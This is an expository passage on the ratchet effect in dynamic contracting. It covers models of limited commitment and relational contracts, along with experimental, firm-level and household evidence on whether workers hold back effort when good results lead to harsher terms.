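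Under the best contract, output and pay gradually fall during this reward phase. In the exploitation phase that follows, the worker makes 4 units for a payment of 5 and never earns a surplus again. At first, workers who have not come forward make slightly less than the efficient 2 units, which makes hiding less attractive. Their output approaches 2 as fewer low-cost workers remain among them.

The employer must be willing to keep its promises throughout the reward phase. It loses about 2.1 a year on each worker in that phase but could earn 7 by cutting the worker's pay, so keeping its promise costs 9.1 per worker each year. If the same number of workers come forward every year, there are about 11.5 workers in the reward phase for each new one, and honoring their contracts for another year costs about 105. In return, the employer identifies one more low-cost worker, who can bring in an extra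 6 a year from next year on, worth 114 today. The employer therefore keeps its promises. With the original high cost of 2, keeping them would cost at least 98 and gain only 67, so the employer would break them and no workers would come forward.

Ekmekci and colleagues prove that this comparison decides the outcome when the parties are patient enough. If costs are proportional to output, low-cost workers reveal themselves when some output q, between the low-cost worker's efficient output and the maximum possible, satisfies

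S_L − S_H > ln[q/(q − q_H)] × [S_L − S_H(q)].

Here q_H is the high-cost worker's efficient output and S_H(q) is the surplus when a high-cost worker makes q units. The logarithm measures the discounted length of the reward phase, and the last bracket is the yearly cost of keeping a promise. If the left side is smaller for every such q, the employer offers everyone the same contract forever. An arrangement in which only some low-cost workers reveal themselves cannot last.

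A wider skill gap helps. When the condition holds, the logarithm is below 1, so lowering the low-cost worker's cost raises the value of the information faster than it raises the price of getting it.

If the workforce is fixed and finite, the employer eventually has too little left to learn, and when the parties are patient, workers reveal nothing. A steady arrival of new workers solves this, and fast enough turnover can make revelation possible even when the condition fails. The result also depends on workers seeing a broken promise to a colleague as a warning about their own treatment. If they can't observe the breach, or think the colleague deserved it, the employer loses much less by breaking its word.

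### When the worker doubts the employer's stake

A firm with only one worker may still keep an informal promise if the relationship is worth enough to it. Suppose the firm earns 10 a year from the relationship as long as it pays the bonuses it has promised, but must turn to a less profitable alternative if it breaks its word. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, it will pay a bonus of up to 0.9 × (10 − 4)/0.1 = 54 if the alternative yields 4 a year, but only up to 18 if it yields 8.

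In Halac (2012), *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, only the principal knows how good its alternative is. A principal with the bargaining power wants to understate its alternative. In the example, a firm whose alternative yields 8 could promise 54, get the effort and then refuse to pay. If the worker has the bargaining power, the principal instead wants to exaggerate its alternative so that the worker demands less.

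According to the 2008 version of Halac's paper, incentives are weaker than they would be if both sides knew the alternative to the relationship, whichever side has the bargaining power. Halac's *Revealing the Value of Relationships* adds that when the parties care enough about the future, the worker can learn what the relationship is worth only if the principal has bargaining power and sometimes breaks its promises. When the hidden information is the worker's cost, and costs lie on a continuum, informal agreements can sort workers into groups but can't separate every type, and output is lower until the sorting is done.

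### When costs or valuations change

If a worker's costs may change, what the employer learns this year is less useful next year, so the worker has less reason to hide it. A contract open to renegotiation may then earn the employer as much as one with full commitment. Battaglini finds in *Optimality and Renegotiation in Dynamic Contracting* that this can be true even when types are highly persistent.

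In the earlier example, costs are either 4 or 6 and have a 90 percent chance of staying the same. If 10 percent of workers start with low costs, the best contract cuts second-year output by 0.20 units for those whose costs have been high in both years. An employer that could choose new terms after a first-year report of high costs would cut it by 0.22, because some of the workers who made that report will now have low costs. The employer therefore doesn't want to raise output, and the original contract stands. If half the workers start with low costs, the planned cut is 1.78, and the employer will want to undo most of it.

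Changing business conditions can also weaken the ratchet effect. Ekmekci and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Acharya and Ortner that a principal can gradually learn an agent's type, in a model where productivity varies. A low-cost worker earns a rent only in years when the employer also wants high-cost workers. In the two-year example this rent was 3 a year. If δ is 0.9, that is worth 27 today if it starts next year, but only 10.5 if a slump means that the employer won't need high-cost workers for another ten years. The employer can then persuade low-cost workers to reveal themselves for much less.

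However, a principal who learns more may not profit from it. Banchio and Yang (2021), in *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment*, study a seller who meets the same buyer twice. The buyer's valuation changes between meetings, but a buyer with a high valuation at the first tends to have a high one at the second. A seller with full commitment would charge less in the second period to a buyer who bought in the first, like a loyalty discount. Without commitment, the seller will charge that buyer at least as much as one who refused, because buying suggests a high valuation. The closest the seller can get to the discount is to charge both the same, so the seller never earns more than by posting the prices for both periods in advance.

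If valuations are evenly spread between 0 and 1 in each period, the seller charges ½ both times and earns ¼ per period. The result holds for any degree of persistence, under technical conditions on how valuations are distributed and on what the seller infers from an unexpected choice. It can fail if high valuations tend to be followed by low ones or if the two goods are substitutes. Kennan found in 2001 that a seller does learn about a buyer whose valuation changes. Banchio and Yang's result implies that the seller earns no more from this learning than from fixed prices.

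### What takes the place of commitment

| Arrangement | What protects the worker | When the protection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Renegotiable contract | The worker's right to insist on the old terms | The worker expects to agree to terms that weaken today's incentives |
| Competition for experienced workers | Offers from other firms | Low costs come from the job rather than the worker |
| Reputation with later recruits | Profit from future cooperation | Competition has removed that profit |
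| Promises to many workers | Information that other workers still hold | Skill gaps are small, or few workers are left to come forward |
| Informal agreement with one worker | The value of the relationship to the firm | The worker can't tell what that value is |
| Changing costs | Information that soon goes out of date | Costs change too slowly |

These arrangements also divide the gains differently. A renegotiable contract raises the employer's profit in the two-year example from 7.31 to 7.38, so the employer has a reason to offer one. Competition for experienced workers eliminates the ratchet effect, but the employer then earns 4 in the first year and nothing in the second, so it would prefer the ratchet effect to the competition.

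## Evidence from firms, experiments and households

Under the ratchet effect, employers respond to good results with harsher terms, and workers hold back because they expect this. Researchers can use a firm's records to check whether its targets rise after a good year. Whether workers hold back is much harder to tell, because a worker who hides ability looks the same as one who has less of it. To find out, researchers need to know what similar people would produce if good results did not lead to harsher terms.

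### Hiding ability in the laboratory

In the early experiments, participants played principals and agents, and the agents chose an output instead of doing real work. The experimenter assigned each agent high or low productivity, and so could see which agents were hiding theirs.

In an experiment by Chaudhuri (1998), the principal set an output quota, and most agents revealed their productivity at once. Cardella and Depew (2016) point out in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* that Chaudhuri's principals seldom raised the quota after seeing high output, so agents had little reason to hide their productivity. The experiment therefore left untested the ratchet effect's prediction that agents restrict output when they expect high output to raise their quota.

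Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems*, ran experimental games between firms and planners in China. Some participants were students, and others were managers who had dealt with planners at work. Productive firms cut their output, as the theory predicts, but play moved towards pooling only gradually and never fully reached it. When the experimenters raised the payments fivefold, more participants behaved strategically from the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and managers, rather than in neutral language, made the managers more strategic but had little effect on the students. Participants seem to have needed time, higher payments or a familiar setting to recognise the strategic incentives that players in the models understand immediately.

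Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) tested whether competition removes the ratchet effect, as Kanemoto and MacLeod had predicted for experienced workers. Workers chose high or low output, and the firm then chose how much to charge them for the right to work. Without competition, many high-ability workers chose low output to avoid the higher charge. Competition among either firms or workers almost eliminated this behavior. Competition among workers presumably helps because a worker who hides ability may lose the job to someone who doesn't.

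### Slowing down at a real task

Cardella and Depew had students at Texas Tech University do a real task, stuffing fundraising letters into envelopes for the university's alumni association in two ten-minute periods. Everyone earned 20 cents per envelope in the first period. In one condition, the rate stayed at 20 cents regardless of output, which showed how much people could do when they had no reason to hold back. In another, anyone who finished more than 29 envelopes in the first period got only 10 cents per envelope in the second.

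Someone able to finish 34 envelopes in the first period and 44 in the second would earn $11.20 by working at full speed in both. Stopping at 29 in the first period would earn them $14.60 for less work.

| What determined the second-period rate | Participants | Average first-period output | Share finishing 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always 20 cents) | 42 | 34.6 | 24% |
| The participant's own output | 45 | 29.4 | 71% |
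| The output of a group of seven | 42 | 33.5 | 29% |
| The output of a group of seven, after a discussion | 49 | 31.7 | 53% |

When participants' own output determined the rate, 36 percent of them finished exactly 28 or 29 envelopes, compared with 2 percent when the rate was fixed. So many people are unlikely to have stopped just short of the limit by accident.

In the group conditions, the rate fell for all seven members if at least four of them finished more than 29. Each member could work at full speed and hope that others would hold back, and output was about the same as with a fixed rate. A three-minute conversation beforehand brought the ratchet effect back, even though the participants worked behind screens and nobody could check who kept to an agreement. The evidence for this result is weaker than for the others, because people who have talked to each other no longer make independent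 choices. When Cardella and Depew compared whole sessions instead of individuals, the difference in median output was still statistically significant, but the difference in average output could have been due to chance.

Accounts from factories also suggest that talk among workers matters. Cardella and Depew quote a case from 1931 in which a man fitting brass plates in a woodworking plant found that he could easily beat the usual number. His colleagues warned him that if the boss noticed, the rate would fall and they would all have to work at his pace.

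Holding back also made people slower later on. In the second period, participants whose own output determined the rate finished 39.8 envelopes on average, compared with 44.6 for those with a fixed rate. Lower pay could have caused part of the gap, since 29 percent of the first group now earned only 10 cents. To check, Cardella and Depew recruited 51 more people who earned 20 cents in the first period and 10 cents in the second regardless of output. These participants averaged 43.6 envelopes, so lower pay explains little of the gap. Cardella and Depew attribute the rest, a loss of at least 9 percent, to missed practice. Most models of the ratchet effect leave out this loss because they treat a worker's ability as fixed.

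No employer made any decisions in this experiment. Participants knew the exact limit and that the cut would follow automatically. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to a penalty they are sure of, but not whether employers would impose one or whether workers would anticipate it.

### Higher targets are not always harder targets

Company records, by contrast, can show how a firm revises its targets, but researchers have to infer why managers perform as they do. For example, Bouwens and Kroos (2011) found that store managers who were on course to meet their annual target sold less in the final quarter. The managers may have been holding back to keep next year's target low. But managers who were unusually lucky in the first nine months would probably sell less in the final quarter anyway.

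*The Ratchet Effect: Theory and Empirical Evidence* (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024) uses a dynamic model to show that earlier tests can find a ratchet effect where there is none. Suppose a sales manager has a target of 100 and sells 110, and the firm raises next year's target to 103. If the extra sales came from a new product that will keep selling, the manager can expect to sell 110 again with the same effort, so the new target is easier to reach than the old one was. The new target is harder to reach if the extra sales came from an exhausting effort that the manager can't repeat, but the firm's records look the same in both cases.

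Matějka and colleagues used nine annual surveys of high-level managers and executives, from 2011 to 2019, to study how difficult managers think their targets are. If good performance leads to harsher terms, it should make the next target seem harder. Firms did raise targets after good performance, as earlier studies had found. But managers who had performed well found their next target easier, which led Matějka and colleagues to reject the ratchet effect.

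The result was stronger where successful managers knew more than their superiors about future performance, and where long-term commitments were more credible. This roughly matches the theory's prediction under full commitment, when a well-informed agent keeps its information rent.

The surveys are good evidence that firms don't generally punish success, but weaker evidence about the reward for an extra unit of effort. In Weitzman's model, an extra unit of effort raises later targets whether or not the manager has also been lucky. If most good years come from lasting improvements, targets can become easier on average even though a manager who simply worked harder would be worse off the next year.

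### Workers who don't notice the ratchet

A firm that runs warehouses for online shopping allowed a more direct test. Its workers collect products for customers' orders and scan each item, so the firm knows their speed minute by minute. Their bonus depends on their speed relative to a target rate. Output rose by about 12.5 percent when the firm introduced this bonus with fixed targets, so the workers respond to incentives.

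The firm then wanted to base targets on workers' own past speed. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, randomly divided 1,294 new workers into two groups. Both groups had the same targets in weeks four to six. The 631 workers in the treatment group knew that their targets for the following three weeks would be the average of their current speed and that of experienced colleagues, while the other 663 knew that their own speed would not affect those targets. If workers hold back because of the ratchet, the treatment group should have been slower in weeks four to six.

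Work was only 0.1 percent slower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.2 percent slower to 1.0 percent faster. Abeler and colleagues estimated from the workers' response to the original bonus that fully rational workers would have slowed down by at least 5.5 percent. Even the workers who stayed long enough to benefit fully from easier targets slowed down by only about 0.5 percent in the sixth week.

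A second trial, with 1,447 workers, gave people more time to learn. For ten months, the average speed of a randomly chosen group determined everyone's targets for the next month. Workers in that group were about 1 percent slower than the others. This trial is a weaker test because each worker had little influence on the average and, as in Cardella and Depew's groups, could rely on others to hold back.

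The workers might have understood the ratchet but feared losing their jobs if they slowed down. To rule this out, Abeler and colleagues invited people from the same warehouse to an online experiment unconnected to the firm. The 430 participants clicked a button as often as they could in 90-second periods. One version copied the warehouse scheme, so more clicks in one period raised the target for the next. In a simpler version, the experimenters subtracted a participant's earnings in one period from their earnings in the next, which made the first period's work worthless.

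| | Warehouse scheme | Simpler scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Average clicks when clicking had a later cost | 440 | 337 |
| Clicks predicted for a fully rational worker | At most 397 | 347 |
| Participants who mentioned a reason to hold back | 19% | 44% |

The prediction for the simpler scheme is well above zero because people clicked about 350 times even when they were paid nothing. Participants behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts under the simpler scheme. Under the warehouse scheme, they behaved as if their clicks would not hurt them later, although many had already worked under a similar scheme for months.

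Abeler and colleagues also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. Under the warehouse scheme, people who got at most one question right did not hold back at all, while those who got two or three right held back somewhat. In representative samples of the population, about 64 percent get at most one right.

To find out what makes the ratchet hard to see, Abeler and colleagues ran further experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They started with the simpler scheme and added the features of the warehouse scheme one at a time. At each step, participants held back less and fewer of them mentioned a reason to hold back. The share who mentioned one was 80 percent under the simpler scheme and fell to 71 percent when the target varied somewhat at random. It fell to 58 percent when working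 fast raised the next target instead of directly reducing later earnings, and to 40 percent when the instructions no longer described the consequences in money.

Among 154 people who took part in both the second warehouse trial and the relevant online experiments, those who showed online that they saw the ratchet, by holding back or mentioning it, also slowed down more in the warehouse. A one-standard-deviation increase in this online measure was associated with a further reduction in speed of about 6 percent.

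Partial awareness may not change behavior much. Abeler and colleagues estimate that the Mechanical Turk participants who faced the warehouse scheme acted as if they took 85 percent of the later cost into account. Yet they clicked 425 times on average, when the best response was not to click at all. Missing the ratchet somewhat reduced workers' utility under the scheme they actually faced, but it raised the firm's profit and the total surplus. The version published in 2025 likewise concludes that workers put in more effort than fully rational workers would, and that this improves efficiency.

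### When the penalty is easy to see

This explanation helps reconcile the laboratory results. Abeler and colleagues note that Chaudhuri's game, in which few agents hid their productivity, resembled the warehouse scheme. In the games run by Cooper and colleagues and by Charness and colleagues, high output led to a simple deduction from later earnings, and participants held back output. Cardella and Depew's limit of 29 envelopes was also easy to notice.

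Several smaller field studies fit the same pattern. In Bellemare and Shearer's experiment at a tree-planting firm, workers could get a higher future piece rate if they planted few enough trees during a trial period. They planted fewer than in a comparison period. Shearer (2022) studied 27 tree planters, who slowed down when they knew that working too fast would lower their rate. Misra and Nair (2011) followed 87 salespeople whose later terms became harsher if their sales passed a threshold, and the timing of their effort was consistent with a ratchet effect.

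Brahm and Poblete (2018) come closest to connecting the two claims inside a firm. They changed the targets of 53 salespeople and found that those whose supervisors had a habit of raising targets after good performance responded less to the new targets. This shows the effect of expectations, since the incentive is the same but people trust it less. The sample is small, though, and supervisors who raise targets may differ in other ways.

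Macartney (2016) studied a bonus for teachers that depended on how much their school's pupils improved on their earlier test scores. A high score in one grade made it harder to earn a bonus for the same pupil in later grades. Macartney compared types of school, controlling for differences between pupils and schools, and found evidence that teachers held back effort. Because the rule was public and fixed in advance, the study tests Weitzman's kind of ratchet rather than the kind that arises when whoever sets the contract can choose new terms. The study infers effort from test scores because nobody measured it directly.

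Allen and Lueck (1999) looked for the ratchet effect in contracts between American landowners and tenant farmers and found little evidence of it. Cardella and Depew suggest this may be because landowners don't choose their tenants at random, which makes old and new tenants hard to compare.

Workers may eventually come to understand the ratchet effect even in a complicated scheme. In the piece-rate factories of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, employers often cut rates without warning and never raised them. Abeler and colleagues suspect that this treatment gave the workers who understood the system a strong reason to explain it to the others.

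### Household consumption and promised utility

Economists have mostly tested the theory of promised utility on households, because surveys record their income and consumption over several years. If an insurer or a group of relatives protects a household as the theory describes, the household's consumption should depend on its past income as well as its current income. But past income also affects the consumption of people who only save and borrow, so economists have to test for a difference in how it affects consumption in the two cases.

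When effort is hidden, the best contract adjusts current pay and promised utility together, so this year's consumption already reflects everything relevant about the past. Once we know this year's consumption, earlier income should not help predict next year's. When income is hidden, earlier income should help predict it, because a household that receives support in a bad year is promised less for the future and consumes less the next year than this year's consumption would suggest. Kinnan (2022), in *Distinguishing Barriers to Insurance in Thai Villages*, used this difference to test several explanations of why villagers insure each other only partly. The data fit hidden income better than hidden effort or the freedom to leave the arrangement.

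In *Dynamic Financial Constraints*, Karaivanov and Townsend (2014) compared whole models instead of testing a single prediction, using one rural and one urban sample of Thai households that run small businesses. The models ranged from full insurance to saving alone and included contracts with hidden effort. For each model, they computed the best arrangement with linear programming, as Phelan and Townsend had done, and then calculated how likely the households' actual choices would be under it.

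In the urban sample, the hidden-effort contract best fitted the combined data on consumption and business. In the rural sample, simple saving or borrowing fitted best when the data included business assets and investment. But rural families smoothed their consumption better than simple saving or borrowing would suggest, and in this respect they looked more like households with a hidden-effort contract. Karaivanov and Townsend attribute the extra smoothing to help from relatives and other networks.

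The two studies disagree about which information problem matters most in the countryside, perhaps because they use different data and compare different sets of models. A good fit shows only that households consume roughly as if someone kept track of promised utility, not that anyone does. Neither study can test immiseration, because the drift is far too slow to show up in a few years of data.
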